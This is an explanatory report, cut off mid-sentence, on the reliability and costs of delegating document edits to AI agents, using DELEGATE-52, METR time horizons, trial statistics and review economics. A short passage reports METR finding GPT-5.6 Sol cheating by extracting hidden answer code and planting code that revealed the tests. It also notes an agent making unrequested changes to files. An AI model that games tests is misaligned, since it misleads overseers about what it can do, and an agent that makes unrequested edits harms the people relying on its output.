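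The scoring program needs to ignore harmless differences, so each domain has its own parser, which turns a document into a list of its parts. For a recipe, the ingredients count for 40% of the score, the steps for 40% and the tips for 20%. Changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score, but rewriting 200 g as 0.2 kg does not. Laban and colleagues also tried GPT-5.4 as a grader, but on documents similar in length to the original, its scores explained less than a quarter of the variation in the parsers' scores.

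Laban and colleagues call a model ready for delegated work in a domain if it scores at least 98% after 20 interactions. They calibrated the parsers so that removing a given share of a document's parts lowers the score by at least that share. A 400-claim ledger could therefore score 98% with eight claims missing, which few finance managers would accept.

### How much the models kept

Laban and colleagues tested 19 models. The table shows the average scores of the three best models and two others, along with a prediction that assumes a constant rate of loss.

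| Model | After 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 | Predicted after 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% | 72% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% | 56% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 73.3% | 64.1% | 39% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5% | 62.1% | 48.3% | 41% |

The three best models lost or corrupted an average of 25% of the content, and the average across all 19 was about 50%. Python code was the exception, with 17 of the 19 models meeting the 98% mark. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro met that mark in only 11 of the 52 domains. Models generally did better on repetitive, highly structured documents than on ordinary prose. After a single round trip, GPT-5.2 averaged 97.3% on science and engineering documents and 89.9% on everyday ones, such as recipes.

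Larger documents lost more content, especially over long runs. The researchers cut documents from five domains, including accounting, to six sizes and gave them to GPT-5.4. After 20 interactions, it had kept 91.4% of the content at 1,000 tokens and 59.9% at 10,000. Each additional 1,000 tokens lowered the score by about 0.7 points after two interactions and 3.6 points after 20. With five documents of each size, the individual scores are noisy, but the trend is clear. A ledger with 400 claims at 25 tokens a line would be 10,000 tokens long, at the top of this range.

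Irrelevant files also did more harm over time. Without them, GPT-5.4's score was 0.4 points higher after two interactions and 6.3 points higher after 20. A test with one clean file and one request would therefore miss most of the damage that a folder full of old policies and unrelated receipts might cause.

### Rare, large losses

Average scores fall smoothly, but individual documents tend to degrade in sudden drops. Laban and colleagues define a critical failure as a loss of at least ten points in a single round trip. These failures accounted for more than 80% of the total loss for every model. In most other round trips, the document came back nearly intact.

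Critical failures were rare in any one round trip but common over a whole series. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a critical failure in 6.5% of its first round trips, and 38.1% of its runs had at least one by the end. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 13.9% and 55.2%. Runs that started well often failed later. About 70% of GPT-5.4's runs had avoided a critical failure by the sixth interaction, but more than a third of those had one by the twentieth.

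Critical failures were severe when they occurred. They lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's score by an average of 19.2 points across all runs, but only 38.1% of runs had any, so the affected runs must have lost about 50 points to them on average. Someone delegating to Gemini 3.1 Pro would therefore get most documents back in fairly good condition and a sizeable minority ruined.

This is why the scores can't be read as success rates. A score of 75% means that three quarters of the content survived on average, not that three out of four documents were acceptable. IT Brew's *Can you block the breach* reported that the best models "corrupted data about one-quarter of the time", which confuses the amount of damage with its frequency. If every ledger in a set of 100 had a single wrong entry, the average score could be above 99%, but an office that needs every entry to be right couldn't use any of them.

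The kind of damage also affects whether anyone notices it. For 38 of the domains, Laban and colleagues counted the parts of each document before and after editing. They attributed any drop in the count to deletion and the rest of the lost score to corruption, meaning content that was still there but wrong. If a 400-line ledger came back with 388 lines and a score of 85%, deletion would account for 3 of the 15 lost points and corruption for the other 12.

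Deletion caused 70% to 73% of the damage by the weakest models, GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano, but only 22% to 27% of the damage by Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. A manager who counted the lines would notice the missing train ticket but not the flight listed at $381. Counting can also miss a deletion if the agent has duplicated another entry, because the number of lines stays the same.

### Short runs and long runs

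If a model lost the same share of its remaining content in every round trip, its score after ten round trips would be its first score raised to the tenth power, which is the product rule applied to content instead of success. GPT-5 scored 91.5% after the first round trip, so a constant rate of loss would leave it at about 41% after ten (0.915¹⁰), but it scored 48.3%. Kimi K2.5 scored 91.1% after the first, which would leave it at about 39%, but it scored 64.1%. All 19 models kept more than a constant rate of loss predicts, though by very different margins.

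One likely reason is that some documents are much harder than others, just as a mix of easy and hard tasks can make an agent's hazard rate appear to fall. Suppose a model keeps 99% of the content in half its documents on each round trip and 83% in the other half. Its average score after one round trip is 91%. Keeping 91% on every trip would leave 39% after ten, but the average across these documents is 53%.

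The main results might also understate the damage that twenty different requests would do, because the test repeats some edits. Most environments have fewer than ten pairs of edits, so some have to be reused. When Laban and colleagues had GPT-5.4 repeat a single pair ten times, it kept 87.1% of the content, compared with 66.9% when it worked through different pairs on the same documents. The other three models in this experiment also kept 18 to 23 percentage points more when the pair stayed the same.

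The losses continued beyond 20 interactions, though more slowly. GPT-5.4 went from 72.9% after 20 interactions to 58.7% after 100 in a separate run.

Laban and colleagues conclude that performance after two interactions doesn't reliably predict performance after 20. For example, GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 started 0.4 points apart and finished 15.8 points apart, in the opposite order. But the overall ranking of models changed little. The same five models led at both points, and the two rankings have a correlation of 0.97 across all 19 models. A short test is therefore a reasonable way to rule out weak models, but it can't separate two models with similar scores, and it gives little idea of how much of a document will be left after many edits.

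### Whether the round trips are realistic

The test counts damage from both steps of a task, such as splitting a ledger by category and then merging it back together. Few people ask for both steps, and the score doesn't show which one caused an error, so the damage may come from a merge that no real user would have requested. The method also excludes edits that have no exact reverse, such as improving the wording of a memo, so it leaves out much of what people ask agents to do with documents.

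A round trip can be too generous as well as too harsh. A model that returned every document unchanged would score 100%, just as an agent that did nothing could pass some of the airline tasks in τ-bench. To check whether models were skipping the edits, Laban and colleagues had GPT-5.4 examine 12,409 editing steps. It judged that the models had attempted at least part of the instruction in 93.8% of the steps, but only part of it in 16.7%. A half-finished edit is probably easier to reverse, so the scores may overstate how well models preserve a document while doing everything the user asked.

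The individual edits are more realistic than the pairs. The researchers designed them around people who might work with each document, such as an auditor or a grant writer. An office may never reverse its edits, but it does change the same file repeatedly. The benchmark is good evidence that damage can build up over such changes. Its 25% figure is a poor estimate of the damage a particular office will see, because that office's files, requests and tools will differ from those in the benchmark.

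### Whether better tools would prevent the damage

In the main experiment, the models had no tools and had to write out every document in full. A model that works this way can damage any line, including lines unrelated to the request. Laban and colleagues therefore also gave four GPT models a simple harness, with tools to read, write and delete files and to run Python programs. All four did worse with the tools. GPT-5.4's final score fell from 71.5% to 68.3%, and the four models' scores fell by about six points on average.

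The software developer Simon Willison objected in an online discussion that reading a file and writing it back is "just round-tripping with an extra step". The harness lacked a tool, common in coding agents, for replacing a chosen passage without changing the rest. The models could have written a Python program to do this, but GPT-5.4 relied on code alone for only 45% of its edits and GPT-4.1 for 10%.

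The objection is strongest for small corrections. If the expense agent ran a program that changed only the thirty hotel amounts, it could not lose the train ticket. The objection is weaker for edits that reorganise a whole document. To split a ledger by category, a model has to read and classify each entry, and a replacement tool doesn't help with that. A program could still move the entries once the model had classified them. A misclassified entry would then end up in the wrong file, but its amount would not change.

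The experiment therefore shows that basic tools aren't enough to prevent damage. It doesn't show how much a well-designed harness would help, and Laban and colleagues say their harness was not state of the art.

### What human checks might catch

No person looked at the documents between interactions. The study's researchers addressed this point in Microsoft's follow-up note of 15 May 2026. They describe DELEGATE-52 as a stress test that does not measure "overall model capability, task success, or user outcomes". They put the loss for strong models at 19% to 34%, which matches the range for the study's five best models, and the average loss for Python at less than 1%.

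Microsoft also says that production systems can reduce the damage through repeated checks, specialised tools and human oversight. That is plausible, but the note includes no measurements of the reduction. In *The hidden corruption tax of AI delegation*, the engineer Danjou makes a similar case for automatic checks, arguing that programmers solved the same problem for human colleagues twenty years ago with programs that inspect every change to the code. Such checks are easiest to apply where a program can detect a fault, which may be why they came first in software. A program can detect that a ledger has lost a line, but it can't detect that $381 should be $318 without the receipt or the old ledger.

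The paper describes the damage as silent, but it didn't test whether people would notice it. Many would surely notice if half of a ledger disappeared in one edit, and they could go back to the previous version. Smaller changes to existing entries would be harder to see. The study has no human baseline, so it can't show whether a human assistant who retyped a ledger 20 times would do better or worse than GPT-5.4. For someone deciding whether to trust an edited file, though, the damage matters more than whether a person would have done better.

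### Newer agents and single edits

The newest model in the study dates from March 2026. GPT models had been improving quickly. GPT-4o kept 14.7% of a document after 20 interactions, while GPT-5.4, released 16 months later, kept 71.5%. The results can't show how much the stronger agents of late 2026 would keep.

In September 2026, Wu and Wu tested a newer agent, OpenAI's Codex, and two other products on their benchmark, OfficeEditBench. Their records list Codex as running gpt-6-sol. On 50 easy tasks, each a small edit to one file, Codex made every requested change but passed only 42 tasks. It failed the other eight because a hidden worksheet had become visible. That might not matter to most users, but it would if the sheet held salaries and the file was going to a client.

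Codex made all the required updates in 49 of the 70 medium-difficulty tasks, but failed another requirement in five of those. WorkBuddy, another of the products, made all the updates in 45 and failed another requirement in eight of those. None of the three products passed any of the 50 hard tasks, which involve a linked spreadsheet, presentation and text document. None of their outputs on these tasks made all the required updates, so preservation was not the only obstacle.

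These figures are a poor basis for choosing between products, because the products had different numbers of attempts and no person judged whether the rejected files were usable. They do show that a recent agent can make the right correction and also change something else in the same file. Each task is a separate request, so the figures don't show how much such changes would accumulate if the agent kept working on the same file.

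## Estimating failure rates for long tasks

The finance manager wants to know how likely the agent is to fail before handing over work that would take an accountant a full day. No public test covers expense-claim tasks of that length. The best-known evidence on long tasks comes from METR and mostly concerns software.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an agent completes half the time. It measures how difficult a task the agent can do, not how long the agent can work. On the tasks they complete, agents are usually several times faster than people. The measurement has four steps:

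1. METR pays professionals to attempt each task, with generally the same instructions and tools as the agent. The length of the task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours.
2. The agent attempts each task six times, and a program scores every attempt. Reviewers then look for attempts in which the agent cheated.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the logarithm of task length.
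4. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%.

If p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes, the curve is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. Every doubling of task length lowers it by β, so a large β means the probability of success falls steeply as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the task length t at which log₂(t) equals α/β.

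GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*, a series of forum posts. Those two points determine the whole curve, which gives GPT-5 a 64% chance of completing a task half as long as its 50% horizon and a 36% chance of completing one twice as long.

A 50% success rate at a given task length is an average over tasks, some of which the model is much more likely to complete than others. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always completed about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A manager with one task of that length may therefore face a chance of failure close to zero or close to 100%, and can't tell which from the time horizon.

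### The November 2026 results

Kinniment and colleagues report that public models now reach horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. If the hazard rate is constant, doubling the horizon halves the hazard rate. An agent with a 27-hour horizon would then fail 19% of tasks that take a person eight hours, and one with a 54-hour horizon would fail 10%.

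Results were weaker on work that needs judgement and gives the agent no quick feedback on whether it is right. According to Newsroom America, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR now rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago, but METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish. The 27-hour figure applies only to tasks with checkable answers. These include much of the expense ledger, but not deciding which doubtful claims belong in the memo.

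### Twelve hours, or between five and 66

Horizon estimates can be very imprecise. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) cites METR's early-2026 estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If the hazard rate is constant, an agent with a 12-hour horizon completes an eight-hour task 63% of the time. At the ends of the interval, the completion rate is 35% and 92%. A manager could reasonably refuse to delegate the task at 35% and delegate it with light checking at 92%, so the estimate is too imprecise to settle whether to delegate.

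The interval is wide because the test had too few tasks that Opus 4.6 failed. Only 19 tasks were longer than eight hours. Opus 4.6 completed 14 of them at least once, and four reliably. To find the task length at which an agent fails half the time, evaluators need many tasks both shorter and longer than that length. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called the task set "nearly saturated", and METR later warned that any measurement above 16 hours on it was unreliable. The new tasks behind the 27-hour figure are meant to address this.

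The human completion times are uncertain too. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) counts 228 tasks in the set and reports that about four people usually attempted each. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid human time and used an expert's estimate instead. Cotra notes that long tasks more often have such estimates, so the human times are least reliable at the task lengths the leading agents have now reached.

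*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) calculates that a systematic error in task lengths as large as the usual difference between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so the 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. METR's method also ignores people who tried a task and failed, and including them raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, since an error that makes all tasks look twice as long doubles every horizon but doesn't change the growth rate. METR's figures are therefore better evidence of how fast agents are improving than of what an agent can do today.

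Nguyen and Fithian allowed the relationship between difficulty and the time a task takes a human to curve, instead of assuming a straight line. They found that it is nearly flat between two and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task in this set is hardly more difficult for an agent than a two-minute one. Moving from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. For the strongest agents, the straight and curved versions give nearly the same result. But the tasks only cover up to roughly 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why longer tasks should follow the same line. The relationship could flatten or steepen again beyond that point.

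The estimate also depends on what counts as success. In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested in the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, its intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed the tests. METR said that the model's estimated horizon depended heavily on how it detected and treated these attempts. Cheating that goes undetected produces false passes, and many false passes make an agent's horizon seem longer than it is.

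### From 50% success to 80% and 99%

Few managers would delegate a ledger to an agent that fails half the time, so they need to know how long a task can be before the agent becomes too unreliable. Under the half-life model, an agent with a 50% time horizon of 27 hours succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of 8.7 hours (27 × ln 0.8 / ln 0.5) and 99% of the time on tasks of 23 minutes.

For GPT-5, the same conversion gives an 80% horizon of 44 minutes, but METR's published figure is 25 minutes. The table applies three curves to an agent with a 27-hour horizon. The second column uses the slope of GPT-5's curve, and the third uses the Weibull curve with a shape parameter of 0.6, a typical estimate for METR's models.

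| | Constant hazard rate | GPT-5's slope | Weibull curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length at 80% success | 8.7 hours | 4.9 hours | 4.1 hours |
| Length at 90% success | 4.1 hours | 1.8 hours | 1.2 hours |
| Length at 99% success | 23 minutes | 6 minutes | 1.4 minutes |
| Chance of completing an eight-hour task | 81% | 73% | 72% |

All three curves agree at 27 hours by construction, and they differ by only nine percentage points for an eight-hour task. The task lengths they give for 99% success, however, differ by a factor of about 17. If the 27-hour figure is right, a manager can infer that the agent would fail between a fifth and just over a quarter of day-long tasks like METR's, but not what length of task is safe to leave unchecked.

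METR does not publish a 99% horizon. It says that measuring one would take many more tasks, and very short ones, which are harder to design and to time people on. Faulty tasks would also distort the result. If one task in 100 is broken so that nobody can pass it, a perfect agent scores 99%, and a very good one appears to have no 99% horizon. The 23-minute figure is therefore an extrapolation from tasks on which agents fail often to a range where hardly anyone has counted failures. Even GPT-5's 80% horizon lies between two and 30 minutes, where the success rate varies little with task length, so a small change in the measured rate changes the horizon a lot.

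The 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, and METR expects the same of horizons at higher success rates. If METR is right and the doubling time stays at 3.6 months, agents would reach 99% success on eight-hour tasks in about 16 months according to the constant-hazard curve, or just under two years according to GPT-5's curve. These estimates are at least as uncertain as the curves, and they apply to tasks like METR's.

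### What a small trial can show

The manager could avoid this extrapolation by testing the agent on the company's own work. Suppose an accountant has already corrected 20 old ledgers, each a day's work, and the agent gets 16 of them right. The observed success rate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 58% to 92%. An agent that fails on 40% of ledgers could produce this result, as could one that fails on 10%. If a second agent got 18 right, the manager would have little reason to think it was better.

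A trial without any failures is also weaker evidence than it looks. If the true failure rate is f, the chance of no failures in n independent tasks is (1 − f)ⁿ. To rule out a given f with 95% confidence, this chance has to be 5% or less, which requires

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − f), or roughly 3/f

An agent that completes 20 ledgers in a row without a failure could still have a failure rate of almost 14%. To show that the rate is below 1%, it has to complete 299 in a row without a failure, and to show that it is below 0.1%, about 3,000.

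A good agent will probably fail such a test. If its true failure rate is 0.5%, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of completing 299 ledgers without a mistake. After one failure, the manager would need about 470 ledgers in total to support the same conclusion.

If each ledger takes a day, an accountant would need well over a year to prepare 299 correct ones. Timing people the way METR does, with four attempts at each task, would take nearly five person-years. The agent's runs take much less time. METR says about 1,000 runs could in theory finish in a day, though repairs and reviews stretch the process to at least a week or two. The manager can save some of the human time by checking the agent's ledgers instead of preparing correct ones in advance. At an hour each, 299 checks take about seven and a half weeks, but checks this short will miss some of the failures that the trial is supposed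 to count.

Running the agent several times on the same ledgers doesn't solve the problem, because its failures tend to be concentrated in particular tasks. Suppose it completes 50 ledgers six times each without a failure. If every ledger gives the same result each time, the 300 runs provide only as much information as 50, and the failure rate could still be almost 6%. Twelve monthly ledgers from one department also provide less information than twelve from different departments if the same unusual policy applies to all of the one department's ledgers.

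By the time a large trial is finished, the agent may no longer be available or worth using. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5. Evaluators also have limited time. METR (2026) had access to Claude Opus 5.5 for ten business days before its release and tested its capabilities on five demanding tasks, one of which involved judging a whole dataset of arguments. METR wanted to know whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research. Five tasks can help answer that question, but they are too few to measure a failure rate of a few per cent, and METR did not claim that they could.

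### From the test to the office

Even a precise failure rate on METR's tasks could not be assumed to apply to expense claims. METR expects time horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. It also treats 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because different people could do them in parallel. Matching receipts can mostly be split up in the same way, so METR would count a month of it mostly as many short tasks rather than one month-long task.

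Cotra suspects that much long work can be divided. Debugging one failing test is hard to divide, but a project that takes a person several months usually splits into smaller pieces. If agents could do every 80-hour piece and coordinate the rest, their time horizon would no longer be a useful limit. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months.

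Another difference is that the people METR times are skilled but new to the task, like a freelancer on the first day. An accountant who has handled the company's claims for years works faster and knows things that aren't in any file, for instance that the sales team's "client dinners" in March are always one event split across several cards. If the accountant needs a day and a skilled newcomer would need three, the task counts as three days on METR's scale. Giving the agent the missing context could shorten that, if the manager remembers what a newcomer wouldn't know.

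Real tasks are also less tidy than METR's, which are self-contained, well specified and possible to score automatically. METR's original study found that agents did worse on messier tasks. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI's models do less well on work that the company's employees assign than on METR's original tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, unaided, 46% of the research tasks handed to them that would take a person two to four hours. A 27-hour horizon with a constant hazard rate would predict 90% to 95%. The comparison is rough, because the agents and scoring differed and employees may hand over the tasks they find most awkward. But the gap of more than 40 points is far larger than the differences between the curves in the table. Success also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring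 training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

The manager's agent may also differ from the one tested. Before a measurement, METR tries the model on a small set of practice tasks and picks a harness that suits it. An office uses whatever harness came with the product, and the supplier may change the model or the instructions without notice, so the results of an earlier trial may no longer apply. Newer versions are usually better on average but can be worse at one kind of work, and the manager would have to repeat at least part of the trial to find out.

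Short trials can give a misleading picture of how models perform on long tasks. In DELEGATE-52, two models scored nearly the same after two edits but were almost 16 points apart after 20.

Rare severe failures are the hardest to estimate. A success rate treats a ledger with one wrong taxi fare the same as a task in which the agent sends an employee's salary details to a client. Suppose a failure as severe as the salary leak happens once in 500 tasks. A trial of 20 ledgers has a 96% chance of containing none, and even a trial of 300 has a 55% chance. An office that delegates 2,000 tasks a year should still expect about four. No practical trial would reveal the rate in advance, so the manager would do better to check what the agent is able to send, delete or pay.

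### Predicting success on a particular task

An average failure rate is less useful than knowing which tasks will fail. Researchers have tried to predict this with item response theory, a method from educational testing that gives every agent an ability θ and every task a difficulty b. In the simplest version, called the Rasch model, the chance of success is

1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

An agent whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of completing it. METR uses a curve of the same shape but measures difficulty by the logarithm of the time the task takes a human.

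*CWE-bench* (2026), a benchmark of defensive computer security, fitted this model to 250 tasks that every agent had attempted four times. On the task of median difficulty, the predicted chance of success was 77% for the top tier of agents, 61% for the middle and 42% for the bottom. Even the strongest agent had a predicted chance below 50% on 66 tasks (interval 48 to 78). The model could estimate the difficulty of these tasks only because agents had already tried them, but a manager needs to know the difficulty of a task that no agent has tried.

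In *Agent Psychometrics*, Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) estimated the difficulty of new programming tasks from their features. They had an AI model rate each task on features such as how much specialist knowledge it needs and how easy it is to verify. They also converted the text into numbers for a statistical model. Besides the problem statement, they used the existing code, the tests and a correct solution. They measured the predictions by discrimination, using the predicted chance of success instead of an agent's stated confidence.

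| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | GSO (making programs faster) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's average success rate only | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| With features of the task | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| With the tasks' actual results | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The features clearly help, but the figures overstate how useful the method is to someone delegating work. They pool many agents, so part of the score comes from telling strong agents from weak ones. That is why the first row is well above 0.5 even though its method ignores the task. With a single agent, that method would give every task the same estimate and score exactly 0.5.

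A manager also has no correct solution to use in the prediction. In 2025, Truong and colleagues published a method that uses only the problem statement. When Ge and colleagues applied it to SWE-bench Verified, it scored 0.76, compared with 0.82 when they added the solution. Predictions were weaker still for benchmarks the model had never seen. The best versions scored 0.70 on SWE-bench Pro and 0.74 on GSO, compared with 0.57 and 0.64 for predictions that ignored the task. An office's own work is more like an unseen benchmark than a familiar one, and Ge and colleagues call such predictions a coarse first estimate.

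Knowing which model and harness an agent used was more useful. Ge and colleagues estimated an agent's ability as the sum of one number for its model and one for its harness. For untested combinations of a model and a harness that had each appeared in other agents, discrimination on SWE-bench Verified was 0.93, almost as high as with the actual results. The estimate of a new agent's ability before it attempted any tasks was about as accurate as one from ten randomly chosen tasks. After about 40 tasks, having this initial estimate no longer helped. The method can't estimate the ability of an agent with an entirely new model, which is often what a manager is deciding about.

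The early steps of a task provide more evidence about whether it will succeed. If eight-hour tasks are an even mix of hard ones, with a half-life of one hour, and easy ones, with a half-life of ten hours, a random task has a 29% chance of success at the start. If someone verifies that the first two hours contain no fatal error, the task is probably an easy one, and its chance of success rises to 52%. That still leaves a 48% chance of failure, and in DELEGATE-52, more than a third of the GPT-5.4 runs that started well had a critical failure later.

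A good start is therefore only mildly reassuring, and the manager can seldom be sure it was good, since early steps with a silent error look normal. An early mistake can be much more informative. If the agent applies the hotel limit to the price including tax on the first hotel claim, the manager can predict the other twenty-nine errors without waiting for the ledger.

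## Checking delegated work in everyday use

To decide whether to delegate the ledger, the finance manager needs to know whether the agent's work costs less than an accountant's after adding the cost of checks, repairs and uncaught mistakes. The manager can make this decision without knowing the agent's exact failure rate.

### When delegation pays

Let b be the share of deliverables that don't meet the acceptance standard, and d the share of those that a review catches. On average, delegation pays if

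agent + review + b × d × repair + b × (1 − d) × loss < person

where each word stands for a cost per task, and the loss is what a missed error eventually costs.

Suppose the agent costs $10 per ledger, a review costs $40, a repair costs $200, and an accountant would charge $300 to do the whole job. The review price is about an eighth of the accountant's, roughly in line with GDPval, where graders spent over an hour on work that takes nearly seven. If 90% of the ledgers are acceptable and the review catches 80% of the bad ones, the expected cost is

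$10 + $40 + 0.08 × $200 + 0.02 × loss = $66 + 0.02 × loss

If a missed error costs $2,000, the total is $106, about a third of the accountant's price. If it costs $20,000, for instance because the company files a wrong tax return, the total is $466 and the accountant is cheaper. The two options cost the same when a missed error costs $11,700.

Out of 100 ledgers, ten are bad and the review catches eight. Once someone repairs those eight, about 2% of the accepted ledgers are still bad.

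The formula also shows when a review is worth paying for. An unreviewed ledger costs $10 + 0.1 × loss, where loss is the cost of a missed error. Skipping the review is cheaper if that loss is less than $700. Most offices could skip the review for a list of restaurant suggestions but not for a ledger.

The comparison overstates the agent's relative cost if it assumes the accountant makes no mistakes. If 1% of the accountant's ledgers also contain an uncaught $20,000 mistake, the accountant costs $500 per ledger, and the agent is cheaper again at $466. But leaving out rare disasters makes the agent look too cheap. A salary leak that happens once in 500 tasks and costs $200,000 adds $400 to the average task, more than everything in the first calculation combined.

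The cost condition is easier to meet than the perfect rubric score that Hong and colleagues would want before handing over a task. An office can save money with an agent that fails one time in ten if finding and fixing the failures is cheap.

### Written conditions and checkpoints

An office can turn its acceptance standard into a routine by writing down each must-pass condition, who checks it, and what they compare. A reviewer can check "For every hotel claim, the price before tax is at most $200 a night, or the ledger shows a cut" more quickly than "The agent applied the policy correctly" because the first condition specifies which two numbers to look at. Programs can check the exact conditions, which leaves the $40 of human time for policy decisions and doubtful cases.

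Some checks work better before the agent finishes. At a checkpoint, the agent stops until a person has reviewed its work so far. For example, the manager might have the agent explain how it interprets each rule in the travel policy before it processes any claims. Suppose that misread rules cause half of all bad ledgers, and that $5 of the manager's time catches every misreading. The share of bad ledgers then drops from 10% to 5%. With a $20,000 loss per missed error, the expected cost drops from $466 to $263, so delegation now costs less than the accountant.

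Checkpoints are also useful just before an irreversible action, such as paying employees or sending the ledger to a client. Adding one before every small edit would take far more time and probably achieve less, because people who have to approve dozens of requests tend to stop reading them.

### How carefully people review agents' work

The 80% catch rate depends on the reviewer paying attention. Most evidence on this comes from programming, where a colleague normally reviews each proposed change, called a pull request, before it becomes part of the program.

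*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, by which time the company attributed about 90% of them to AI. Total pull requests had grown 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

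The share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%. Because volume also grew, roughly nine times as many changes were merged each month without human review. The share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while approvals without a comment roughly doubled. An approval without a comment doesn't prove that nobody read the change, since good work may not need one, but at least some of the extra changes probably did.

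AI-written changes took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging than other changes by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. The company kept up mainly by having work bypass its human reviewers.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. Someone other than the author had formally reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without signs of AI use, and the rate for AI-assisted ones was typically about eight percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a few very active people caused most of it. The review rate fell below 30% for people running fleets of agents, but their rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before such tools were in use, so agents can't explain all of the difference.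 Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) found a human reviewer on 44% of 268 merged pull requests from agents, which fits the same pattern, though the sample is small.

Some teams skip human review on purpose. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes the software company StrongDM's instructions to its agents, which state that code "must not be reviewed by humans". On other teams, reviewers can tire from the volume of work and start to skim or skip reviews.

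Hurrying a review can raise the total cost. Suppose a quick look at a ledger costs $20 instead of $40 but catches only half of bad ledgers. If each missed error costs $2,000, the expected cost rises from $106 to $140, and the share of accepted ledgers that are bad rises from 2% to 5%. The largest loss per missed error at which delegation still saves money falls from $11,700 to $5,200.

### Why a second check may add little

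Teams with overloaded reviewers can add an AI reviewer. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Developers surveyed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* said AI review improved quality and speed, but those who used it didn't report less difficulty keeping up. Teams with the heaviest load may be the first to adopt AI review, which would hide some of its benefit.

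How much a second check catches depends on whether it misses the same errors as the first. If 10% of ledgers are bad and one check catches 80% of those, 2% of all ledgers are bad and undetected. A second check that also catches 80%, and whose misses are unrelated to the first's, reduces this to 0.4%, because both checks miss 4% of the bad ledgers (0.2 × 0.2).

Now suppose neither check can detect certain errors because, for example, both rely on the same misreading of the hotel limit. Each check still catches 80% of bad ledgers overall, and for errors they can detect, one check missing an error doesn't change the chance that the other misses it. The table assumes the second check costs $5 and a missed error costs $20,000.

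| Share of bad ledgers that neither check can detect | Ledgers still bad after both checks | Expected cost per ledger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4% | $154 |
| 10% | 1.1% | $295 |
| 20% | 2.0% | $471 |

In the last row, the first check already catches everything that either check could, so the second only adds $5 to the cost. Without a second check, the expected cost was $466. A blind spot covering a tenth of the bad ledgers eliminates nearly all of the saving over a $300 accountant.

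The manager can make a second check more useful by basing it on different evidence. A second AI reviewer that reads the agent's memo and agrees that it sounds right will probably repeat any mistake in it. A reviewer that gets the receipts and the policy, but not the agent's conclusions, has a better chance of noticing a problem. A program can also add up the receipts directly, and its result doesn't depend on how well the agent's explanation is written.

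The manager can also test whether both checks miss the same errors by planting known errors in a few old ledgers and recording which ones each check finds. Comparing the two checks' findings on real work is less reliable. If the first check finds 16 ledgers with errors, the second finds 15, and 12 are on both lists, a standard estimate of the total is 16 × 15 / 12, or 20. Together the checks have found 19, which suggests that they missed one. But this estimate assumes that the checks miss errors independently. Ledgers whose errors neither check can detect won't appear on either list, so the real total could be much higher.

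### Sampling finished work

Factories have long faced the problem of judging more goods than anyone can inspect. In acceptance sampling, which engineers at Bell Telephone Laboratories developed in the 1920s, an inspector draws n items at random from a batch of N and accepts the batch if at most c of them are defective. If the batch contains D defective items, the chance that the sample contains exactly i of them is

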